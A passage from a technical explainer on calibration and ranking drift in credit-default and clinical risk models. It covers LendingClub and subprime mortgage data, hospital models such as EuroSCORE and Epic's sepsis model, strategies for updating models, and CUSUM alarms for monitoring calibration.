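Even the strong level is borderline. Its average margin was 0.055, which passes, if each of the three random-forest runs counts separately, but 0.048, which fails, if each type of model counts once. How to count the runs was one choice the researchers had not fixed in advance. They report the results as a curve and do not declare a pass.

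The low AUC makes it harder to detect a change in the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default, because when inputs predict default only weakly, such a change has little effect on performance. The audit is good evidence that ranking did not collapse, and fairly good evidence that a new intercept would have removed most of the calibration error. It is weak evidence that the relationship stayed the same.

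### Unfinished loans

The rise from 15.6% to 23.3% may be partly an artefact of which loans the dataset includes. According to its documentation, the *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024) leaves out loans still in progress and keeps only those that borrowers had fully repaid or LendingClub had written off, about 60% of the original records.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans, of which 150 will eventually default. After two years, 120 have defaulted, 500 borrowers have repaid early, and 380 are still paying. The default rate among the finished loans is 120/620, or 19.4%, compared with an eventual 15% for all 1,000. If 700 borrowers had repaid early, the rate among finished loans would be 120/820, or 14.6%. The bias is largest for recent loans.

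Shoeibi and colleagues could not estimate it from this dataset. They looked for a pattern by month of issue within each year, but the results were inconclusive.

If the whole rise came from unfinished loans, the old PDs were right, and a lender that repaired the model with the new intercept would overestimate every borrower's risk. Rule B cannot distinguish the two situations, but a lender can do so from its own records by comparing loans at the same age, for instance by counting defaults within 12 months of issue for both years.

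### Four ways of maintaining a model

The intercept shift in the audit used the outcomes of the 2016 loans, which no lender knew when making those loans. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested updates that use only loans from earlier years. They used the same dataset as the audit, so their results are not independent of it.

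They trained gradient-boosted trees on loans made before 2010 and compared four policies from 2010 to 2018. The first left the model unchanged. The second recalibrated it every year on the previous year's loans, using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to probability. The third retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth acted only when a trigger fired.

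The trigger starts from a drift score, which averages how far the distribution of each input has moved from recent years. If the score is below about 0.03, the lender does nothing. Between about 0.03 and 0.05, it recalibrates if ECE has reached 0.094. Above about 0.05, it retrains, and also recalibrates if ECE has reached 0.094 or AUC has dropped to 0.566. Over the nine years, the trigger led to one retraining and two recalibrations.

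| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in ECE, ignoring direction.

Yearly retraining had the best AUC and ECE. Its AUC was 0.053 higher than the untouched model's, which would count as a large oracle gap in the audit, where fresh models gained less than 0.02 over three-year-old models. The gain was probably larger here because Rahman and Tabassum trained their first model on only two and a half years of early loans, so much of the gain may come from replacing a poor first model.

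Rahman and Tabassum assume costs of 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration, without measuring either. The trigger policy's one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 units, but its reported cost is 12. They do not explain the difference, but counting the policy's initial training step would add exactly 5. The untouched model also needed initial training, yet its reported cost is 0. If initial training were left out for the trigger policy too, its cost would be 7, less than that of yearly recalibration.

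The comparison between the trigger and yearly retraining does not depend much on the weights, because three updates will cost less than nine retrainings unless recalibration is unusually expensive. But these costs omit the value of better ranking, and AUC was 0.020 lower with the trigger. In the earlier three-band lender example, a fall of about that size raised credit losses by a tenth, an increase that could easily exceed the cost of retraining.

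The trigger's results are also flattering, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its drift thresholds on the same nine years they tested it on. They tried 69 pairs of thresholds, which produced 23 different update histories, and chose the one with the lowest volatility among those with a cost of 15 or less. An alternative with one fewer recalibration had a slightly lower cost and a better mean ECE (0.026 against 0.032), but they rejected it because it was more volatile. That seems the wrong priority for a lender that uses PDs to set prices, because a model whose PDs are wrong by the same amount every year has no volatility, and correcting it counts as volatility.

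Rahman and Tabassum found that yearly recalibration lowered the average ECE but made it vary more from year to year, and they suggest that the flexible step function was fitting noise in single years. An intercept shift has only one number to estimate, so it should fit less noise, but they did not test one. The differences in volatility are also uncertain. They estimated intervals by resampling the nine years, which scrambles the order that volatility depends on. The interval for the model that was not recalibrated starts at 0.033, above its actual volatility of 0.032.

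A more serious weakness is that the trigger ignores calibration unless the inputs have moved. In the year when defaults doubled, the drift score would be zero, like the population stability index, so the lender would do nothing however high ECE went. Poor calibration should be able to trigger an update by itself.

The experiment also assumes that the lender knows every loan's outcome at the end of the year. To predict defaults on 2015 loans, the yearly policy retrains the model on loans from 2012 to 2014, many of which borrowers would still have been repaying. A real lender would have to use older loans or an early sign of default, such as missed payments, so all three updating policies would probably do worse in practice.

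### Mortgages in 2005–2009

US mortgages are a harsher test than LendingClub loans. Lenders relied on credit scores such as FICO and VantageScore, where a higher score means the borrower is less likely to default.

VantageScore (2011) followed borrowers with scores from 731 to 750, on a scale from 501 to 990. Among those with real-estate loans, 1.46% fell at least 90 days behind in 2003–2005, and 7.97% did in 2007–2009. A lender that still used the older rate would have expected fewer than a fifth of the defaults that occurred.

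In *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* (2010), Yuliya Demyanyk of the Cleveland Fed compared subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) from 2005, 2006 and 2007. She counted serious delinquencies in the first 12 months of each loan, so that the newer loans' shorter histories would not distort the comparison. In each year, borrowers with higher scores had lower delinquency rates. But delinquency rose from year to year in every score group, and by 2007 borrowers with scores above 700 were doing as badly as those with scores between 500 and 600 had done in 2005. VantageScore's *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009) likewise found that default rates rose steadily as scores fell, even in California, where defaults on new real-estate loans had increased by more than 900%.

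VantageScore sells the score it was evaluating, but the Cleveland Fed does not, and their findings agree. However, checking that borrowers with higher scores did better is a weak test of ranking quality. If the three-band lender had 49, 50 and 51 defaults in its bands, the order would be correct, but AUC would be only 0.505.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking weakened. VantageScore reports that the curve relating scores to defaults became slightly flatter among good borrowers. In its sample of real-estate loans, near-prime borrowers (the group just above subprime) had foreclosures and other severe credit events at 25% of the subprime rate for loans made in 2002–2003 and 42% for loans made in 2005–2006.

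Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, studied more than seven million subprime mortgages made between 2000 and 2006. An appendix gives the risk of default by credit score and house-price growth. The figures below are for loans with a low introductory rate for two years, and they show the risk relative to that of borrowers with the highest scores when house prices were rising fast.

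| House-price growth | Top quarter of scores | Second | Third | Bottom quarter | Bottom ÷ top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1% to 8% | 8.8 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 25.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% or less | 18.8 | 28.3 | 37.2 | 56.3 | 3.0 |

The order is the same in every row. House prices, which the scores do not include, mattered more than the scores did. Borrowers with the best scores in a stagnant market were almost four times as risky as those with the worst scores in a booming one. Risk also rose by a larger factor for borrowers with the best scores (19) than for those with the worst (11). Changing only the intercept would therefore have left PDs too low for the best borrowers and too high for the worst, so the lender would have needed to correct the slope too.

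Bhardwaj and Sengupta conclude that FICO's ranking of borrowers stayed fairly stable. They measured how much the chance of going two years without falling 90 days behind differed between neighbouring score groups. Without adjustment, the gap between scores of 540–579 and 580–619 shrank from 4.5 percentage points for loans made in 2000 to 1.7 for loans made in 2006. With narrower groups, 2006 borrowers at 580–599 did slightly worse than those at 560–579, reversing the ranking. After they controlled for other loan features and local economic conditions, the reversal disappeared and the gaps were generally wider in later years.

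Their explanation is that lenders used good scores to justify taking other risks. Lenders let borrowers with higher scores borrow more against the value of the home and provide less proof of income. The score could still rank borrowers, but it became worse at ranking the loans that lenders made. The adjusted figures help identify the cause, but the unadjusted ones matter more for predicting losses.

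The wider gaps after adjustment do not prove that the ranking improved, because percentage-point gaps grow when defaults do. In the doubled year, the gaps between the three bands doubled while AUC hardly moved. The same study's relative measure is less favourable. After adjustment, borrowers scoring 740 or more had 29% of the default risk of those below 540 for loans made in 2000, 19% for loans made in 2004 and 33% for loans made in 2006. The ranking was therefore somewhat weaker in 2006 than at its best, but not much weaker than at the start.

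Lenders could have corrected for much of the rise in risk without changing the score. VantageScore publishes a yearly chart that converts scores to default rates, which amounts to recalibrating default rates without changing the ranking. The Cleveland Fed cites VantageScore's example of a lender that accepted scores of 750 and above in 2003 and expected 0.8% of loans to default. By 2006–2008 the default rate at the same cut-off was 1.6%, and the lender would have had to raise the cut-off to 810 to get back to 0.8%. But each chart describes the previous two years, so a lender that followed it would still have reacted late when defaults were rising fast.

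The same kind of shift has happened since the COVID-19 pandemic began. FICO reports that repayment at a given score was unusually good early in the pandemic, when governments and lenders were supporting borrowers, and then moved back towards earlier levels. It also reports that the score continued to separate good borrowers from bad. FICO advises lenders to check the calibration of their own models when repayment at a given score shifts like this.

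## Hospital risk models over years of use

Over years of use, hospital risk models tend to overestimate risk, unlike credit models in a downturn, which underestimate it. As care improves, fewer patients die or develop complications than the models predict, though the ranking of patients by risk often holds. Monitoring is harder because doctors act on the predictions, and successful treatment changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the model.

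### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals nationwide in 2003, using methods that included logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They then tested each model, unchanged, on admissions from the next nine years.

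All seven models of kidney injury risk kept their ranking quality but increasingly overpredicted risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. If only the base rate had changed, every patient's odds of kidney injury would have fallen by about a fifth, and a predicted risk of 20% would have corresponded to a true risk of about 16.5%.

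As the rate of kidney injury fell, patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and they took more medication, so not only the base rate shifted. Davis and colleagues found that the falling rate of kidney injury was strongly linked to the growing overprediction, while changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury coincided with differences between the models. Overprediction grew over time for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. Those two were also well calibrated over a range of predictions that covered more of the admissions.

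Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also covers death within 30 days of admission. Davis found much the same pattern, except that a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which keeps coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest. For mortality, the models that drifted less were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. This may be because a model stays calibrated through such a change only if it is right for every kind of patient, and flexible models come closer to that than a plain regression. But that doesn't explain the result for the penalised regression, which is no more flexible than the plain one.

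Other studies found the opposite. According to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients in a study of hospital readmissions, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In another study, a random forest had a slope of 1.41. The review attributes the slope of 1.41 to overfitting, which is doubtful because overfitting normally pushes the slope below 1. Davis's advice to check regressions more often than machine-learning models is reasonable for models like the ones in the thesis, but the evidence is too mixed for a general rule.

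Ranking quality can also decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. Four machine-learning models that predicted in-hospital death remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined in performance.

### EuroSCORE and falling death rates

EuroSCORE predicts the chance that a heart-surgery patient will die in hospital. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

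The average predicted death rate rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The researchers suggest that surgeons became more willing to operate on such patients as anaesthesia and postoperative care improved. The actual death rate fell by about a third, even though the patients were at higher risk. If EuroSCORE had overpredicted by the same proportion in 2011 as in 2001, about 5.6% of patients would have died in 2011, twice the actual figure. So the death rate for patients with a given score roughly halved.

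An outdated score can hide bad care. In 2011, a hospital with an average mix of patients could have had a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, and still appeared to be doing better than expected when it compared its deaths with EuroSCORE's predictions.

### Choosing an update

In *Methods for Updating a Risk Prediction Model for Cardiac Surgery*, Siregar and colleagues used Dutch data to update a later version of EuroSCORE in five ways. The simplest changes only the intercept. Logistic recalibration changes the intercept and slope, and model revision re-estimates the individual coefficients. A closed test procedure uses a series of significance tests to choose among such updates, and Bayesian modelling combines the old coefficients with the new data.

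More complex updates can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that balances this benefit against the need for data. The test compares the accuracy of the candidate updates, accounts for the uncertainty from a limited sample, and favours a simple update unless a more complex one is clearly better. It also works for models such as random forests, unlike methods that rely on regression coefficients.

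In simulations, its choices mostly matched the cause of the drift:

| What changed | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Rate of the outcome | New intercept |
| Relationship between inputs and outcome | Refitting |

These updates calibrated the models at least as well as more complex ones did. The test was less successful on two models from the veterans' hospitals. When there were few recent patients, it selected simpler updates than later results justified. A result of "no update" on a small sample is therefore not evidence that nothing has changed.

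Unnecessary updates can also do some harm. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate was constant, every updating method gave slightly worse calibration than leaving the model alone. When the rate rose or fell steadily, the calibration intercept of the model left alone moved further from 0 at each check. Its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, and its ranking quality was the same as the updated models'.

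Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. The original model used data from 2,853 patients from 2007–2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then followed 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, of whom 13.2% died, and updated the model every quarter, using data from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters.

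| Strategy | AUC, one quarter of data | Slope | Brier score | AUC, eight quarters | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| New intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.80 | 0.113 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.92 | 0.113 |
| Closed test procedure | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 | 0.600 | 0.64 | 0.114 |
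| Refit | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.602 | 0.76 | 0.113 |

Refitting on a single quarter of data did very poorly. The slope was 0.02, which means the differences between patients' predictions were almost entirely noise. The average quarter had about 60 deaths, and refitting estimated 15 parameters, so there were only about four deaths per parameter. With eight quarters of data, refitting did nearly as well as recalibration but never better. Yearly retraining did beat recalibration on LendingClub loans, but a lender has far more defaults to learn from than a transplant registry has deaths.

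Predicting 13.2% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.115, better than the original model's and only slightly worse than those of the recalibrated models. Recalibration removed the overprediction, but it could improve the scores little further because the models' AUC was only about 0.6.

The experiment favored frequent updating. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on patients who had transplants in the first quarter of 2010 and applied it to patients from the second quarter, but a hospital would not know the first group's one-year survival until 2011. A hospital could still update the model every quarter, but each update would have to use patients treated at least a year earlier.

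### Calibration curves that change with each patient

Updating a model on a fixed schedule can be too slow when care changes suddenly and unnecessary when nothing changes. In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis proposes monitoring calibration continuously and updating the model when calibration deteriorates.

The first component is a calibration curve that changes slightly whenever a new outcome arrives. In a simple version, the curve converts a prediction $p$ into a current estimate of the true risk, $q$, with $\text{logit}(q) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$. It starts at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which means no correction. After each patient, with outcome $y$ equal to 1 or 0,

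$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(y-q), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y-q)\,\text{logit}(p)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the curve adapts. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the curve gives a patient a risk of 10%. If the patient has the event, $a$ rises by 0.009, and if not, it falls by 0.001. When one such patient in ten has the event, the rises and falls cancel out. When only one in twenty does, the falls add up to more than the rises, and the curve moves down. A larger step makes the curve follow real changes faster but also react more to chance.

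The second component is a drift detector. For each patient it records the gap between the model's prediction and the curve, and it keeps a window of recent gaps. It repeatedly compares the older part of the window with the newer part. If the gaps have grown by more than chance would explain, it signals drift and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while calibration is stable and shrinks after a change. (Formal alarms for this kind of repeated checking set explicit limits on false alarms.)

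The patients left in the window are the natural data for an update, and a hospital can then use the 2019 test to choose which update to make. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, reports that the system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data. Most of the patients left in the window in those tests had arrived after the drift began, which matters because recalibrating on a mix of patients from before and after a change corrects only part of the error.

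A fixed window is simpler. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The models' calibration deteriorated during the pandemic. After every 500 new patients, the researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated a model if its integrated calibration index exceeded 0.03. This index is similar to ECE but uses a smooth curve instead of bins. For the main model, every updating method lowered the index by about 0.10, so without updates its predictions must have been off by around 10 percentage points on average. The AUCs were similar, and updating only the intercept worked almost as well as updating the slope too. The researchers tuned the window and threshold to their own data, so other hospitals would need to choose their own.

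Triggered updates may not be much better than scheduled ones when change is slow. Tanner et al. (2024) found that both worked better than no updating over ten years of predictions for people with cystic fibrosis.

### When AUC falls because patients are more alike

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, found the reverse of the kidney-injury pattern. They built and tested models of cardiovascular risk on the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. In one check, they moved the prediction date from one year to five years after the start of each person's follow-up, and predicted events over the five years after that date. At each prediction date, they included only people who were still under follow-up and had not yet had a cardiovascular event.

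| | Women, year 1 | Women, year 5 | Men, year 1 | Men, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 826,655 | 455,388 | 850,304 | 481,009 |
| AUC (C-index) | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.814 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The C-index, a version of AUC for events that happen at different times, fell considerably. Calibration worsened only slightly, with some overprediction at the later dates. An average error of 0.4 percentage points is small, though less so in a group whose median age at the start was about 35 and whose risk was mostly very low.

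Sperrin and colleagues think ranking probably declined because many high-risk people had an event in the first five years and so left the group. The people who remained were healthier and more alike, which made them harder to rank. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. The number of women fell by 45%, and heart attacks and strokes can't account for most of that in such a young group. The group may also have changed because people switched doctors or their records ended. In addition, when the method makes a prediction at a later visit, its baseline model uses blood pressure, weight and cholesterol from the first visit, and these old measurements may rank people less well.

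A change in the mix of risk levels can lower AUC by itself, as it did for the three-band lender. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk and half have a 20% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. AUC is 0.671. If the high-risk group shrinks to a tenth of the patients, AUC falls to 0.611.

A case-mix-adjusted benchmark separates this effect from a fault in the model. The analyst takes the predicted risks of the current patients and calculates the AUC they would produce if they were all correct:

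$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} p_i(1-p_j)\,\left[\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\right]}{\sum_{i\ne j} p_i(1-p_j)}$$

Each pair counts in proportion to the chance that patient $i$ has the event and patient $j$ does not. Analysts use the same idea to estimate a scorecard's performance before defaults are known, but here the outcomes are available, so the analyst can compare the benchmark with the observed AUC. In the example, the benchmark falls from 0.671 to 0.611. If the observed AUC is also about 0.61, the change in patients explains the whole drop. If it is 0.56, the AUC has fallen by another 0.05 for some other reason.

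The analyst may correct the intercept before calculating the benchmark, but shouldn't correct the slope. In the three-band lender's flat year, for example, correcting the slope would give every borrower a PD of 5%. The benchmark would then be 0.5, the same as the observed AUC, and a complete loss of ranking would look like a harmless change in the mix of borrowers.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a related adjustment for 104 cardiovascular models. The models' median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data from clinical trials, which tend to recruit patients who are similar to one another. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median AUC on the trial data to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trial patients being more alike, and the rest was unexplained.

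### The Epic sepsis model

Sometimes a model's ranking is already weak when a hospital first measures it. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Recalibration couldn't have fixed this, because the model ranked patients poorly. Epic has since released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients.

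Researchers at Mass General Brigham evaluated another Epic model, which checks hourly for early signs of kidney injury, and found it moderately successful, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Epic Risk Model Moderately Successful at Predicting Acute Kidney Injury*.

A developer's AUC is a poor baseline for monitoring because a model's performance varies so much between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a COVID-19 mortality model that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but in a new group the AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that finds an AUC of 0.65 can't tell from the developer's figure whether the model has deteriorated or never worked well there. It needs a baseline from its own patients, preferably from before doctors start using the predictions.

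Even a good local AUC may depend on hospital routine. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Such a model could lose much of its ranking quality if the hospital bought new scanners, even if its patients stayed the same.

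### When treatment makes correct predictions look wrong

If a model prompts effective treatment, some of the events it predicts will not happen. Suppose the hospital with half its patients at 5% risk and half at 20% has 1,000 patients in each group. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk. The high-risk group then has 100 events instead of 200. The model seems to overpredict by a factor of two in that group, and AUC falls from 0.671 to 0.590. The case-mix benchmark stays at 0.671 because the patients are the same, so the gap between the benchmark and the observed AUC wrongly suggests a fault in the model.

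Suppose the hospital now recalibrates the model. It predicts 10% for the high-risk group, which is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating these patients and the number who have the event returns to 200. The new prediction was accurate for patients who receive treatment, but the doctors needed to know the risk without treatment. This is the reverse of the self-fulfilling prophecies that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, where a model appears accurate while harming patients.

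Retraining has the same problem. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, describes simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues using data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. With its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% in specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. The size of the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works.

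Overprediction can have causes other than feedback. The veterans' kidney models can't have caused their own drift, because researchers tested them on old records and no doctor had seen the predictions. Treatment can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a model that overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care when tested in several countries, possibly because admission policies and sedation differed. A hospital that sees overprediction should therefore find out who received treatment, and whether the prediction prompted it, before changing the model.

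Comparing treated with untreated patients can make a treatment look harmful, because doctors treat the patients they consider most at risk. Sperrin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary model put her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.7% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% without them. When they fixed the drugs' effect at an estimate from published research, her predicted risk was 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

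This gives doctors a more useful prediction, but it is harder to check because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. Sperrin and colleagues constructed the missing outcomes using the treatment effects they had built into the models, so good calibration on those outcomes does not prove that the effects are right. A different method, which reweights people who stayed on one treatment, made their final model look miscalibrated. But that result is not reliable either, because a small share of the patients carried most of the weight and the method got the direction of the treatment effects wrong.

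A hospital could check calibration and AUC more cleanly by withholding the predictions for a small random group of patients and measuring both in that group. Lenders do something similar when they approve a few applicants they would normally decline, but here patients may miss a useful treatment. Where that risk is unacceptable, the hospital can at least keep the original predictions and record every treatment they prompted, so that whoever later updates the model does not mistake prevented events for low risk.

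## Alarms for calibration checked after every outcome

A bank that tests its model once a year may use wrong probabilities for months after it has enough data to show they are wrong. Running the same test every day, as outcomes come in, could reveal the error sooner. But a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run, so over many runs a false alarm becomes almost certain.

### Why a yearly test cannot run every day

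If an analyst tests each day's outcomes separately at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model will cause an average of 12 or 13 false alarms over 250 working days. The chance of a year with no false alarms is about 3 in a million.

If the analyst instead tests all the outcomes so far, each day's result is close to the previous day's, so the error builds up more slowly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers repeat a 5% test on growing data:

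| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the gap between observed and predicted rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed limit. The Basel traffic light has the same weakness, since its error rates apply to a single window of 250 days.

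A bank that tests many grades can divide the significance level by the number of tests, but this solves the problem only if the analyst knows that number in advance. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated a lender that estimates its model's calibration slope every month for three years. All 36 of the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true slope in only about 15% of simulations. Dividing the 5% by 36 raised that share to about 95%, but made the intervals more than 50% wider, and the guarantee covered only those 36 months.

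### False alarms, run length and delay

Three quantities describe an alarm that runs continuously. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, either at a single check or over the whole monitoring period. The *average run length* is the average number of checks before an alarm, which should be long for a calibrated model. The *detection delay* is the number of checks between a change and the alarm.

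False alarms can come early even when the average run length is long. If each check has a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 200 checks, but half of runs end in a false alarm within 138 checks and a tenth within 21.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for clinical risk models, measured this trade-off in 48 runs with a shift planted in each. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 windows of data, and the number of shifts detected fell from 41 to 38.

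### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence until the total crosses a limit. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and it became standard in factory quality control. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapt it to calibration. Their version needs only predictions and outcomes, so a deployer can use it without access to the model's internals.

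The chart compares two hypotheses. If the model is well calibrated, a case with prediction $p$ has the event with probability $p$. If it is miscalibrated in a particular way, the probability is

$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

On the log-odds scale, this is $\ln\delta + \gamma\,\text{logit}(p)$, so $\ln\delta$ is a calibration intercept and $\gamma$ is a calibration slope. The analyst chooses $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in advance to describe the smallest error worth catching quickly. Setting $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ doubles everyone's odds. Setting $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$ describes predictions that are too extreme.

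Each outcome $y$ then adds or subtracts evidence, measured by the log-likelihood ratio:

$$W=\ln\frac{g(p)^{y}\,(1-g(p))^{1-y}}{p^{y}\,(1-p)^{1-y}}$$

Suppose the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of default, and a borrower has a PD of 10%. Doubling the odds raises the PD to 18.2%. A default adds ln(18.2/10) = 0.60 to the chart's statistic, and a repaid loan subtracts 0.095. The average change per borrower is −0.026 if the PD is right and +0.031 if the odds have doubled.

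The chart keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

Without the floor at zero, a long period of good calibration would push the sum far below zero, and the evidence of a later failure would first have to cancel that out.

Franck and colleagues set the control limit by simulation. At each step, they draw thousands of artificial outcomes from the model's predictions, update a running sum for each, and place the limit so that a chosen share $\alpha$ of the sums lies above it. They drop the sums above the limit before the next step. A calibrated model therefore has about the same chance of a false alarm at every step, and its average run length is about $1/\alpha$.

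The chart could save time for the lender with three bands of 1,000 borrowers. For simplicity, suppose the limit $h$ is fixed. A calibrated model then takes at least $e^h$ outcomes on average to cause a false alarm, so $h$ = 10.3 allows at most about one false alarm per 30,000 borrowers, or ten years of this lender's business. In the year when defaults double, the sum rises by an average of 0.021 per borrower and reaches the limit after about 490 outcomes. If outcomes arrive evenly, that takes about two months. The chart shortens the wait for the test, but the lender must still wait a year for each outcome.

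The choice of alternative matters more when events are rare. In the flat year, 5% of borrowers default in every band, so the predictions are much too extreme, which suggests setting $\gamma$ = ½. With $\delta$ = 1, however, that setting turns PDs of 1% and 10% into 9% and 25%. The alternative then includes a large rise in defaults that never happened, so the chart's sum would fall on average. Combining $\gamma$ = ½ with $\delta$ = ¼ keeps the average PD at 5%, and the sum would then cross the same limit after about 720 outcomes.

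In the simulations by Franck and colleagues, a chart with $\alpha$ = 0.005 raised a false alarm after an average of 234 outcomes when the predictions were calibrated. When the true odds were double the predicted ones, it raised the alarm after an average of 37. Most lenders could expect detection to take longer, because the simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the odds double, an outcome with a prediction of 50% provides on average about fifteen times as much evidence of the change as one with a prediction of 1%.

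### New kinds of image

The researchers also tested the chart on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability that an image shows a vehicle. Its raw scores were far too extreme, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.17. At that slope, a raw score of 99% corresponds to a true probability of about 66%. They therefore recalibrated the scores on 2,500 images before monitoring began and set $\alpha$ to 1 in 100,000.

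When training had included every type of image, the chart raised no alarm over 7,500 images. In another run, the researchers left birds and planes out of training, recalibration and the first 3,500 monitored images. From image 3,501, birds and planes made up half of the stream. The chart raised the alarm at image 3,533, after about 16 bird or plane images.

The change was abrupt, and the delay comes from a single run. If new types appeared only now and then, detection would take longer. Detection also depended on the alternative tested, since charts for predictions that were too low or too extreme detected the change, but charts for predictions that were too high or not extreme enough did not. A deployer that doesn't know which kind of error to expect can run all four, but must then lower $\alpha$ on each to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

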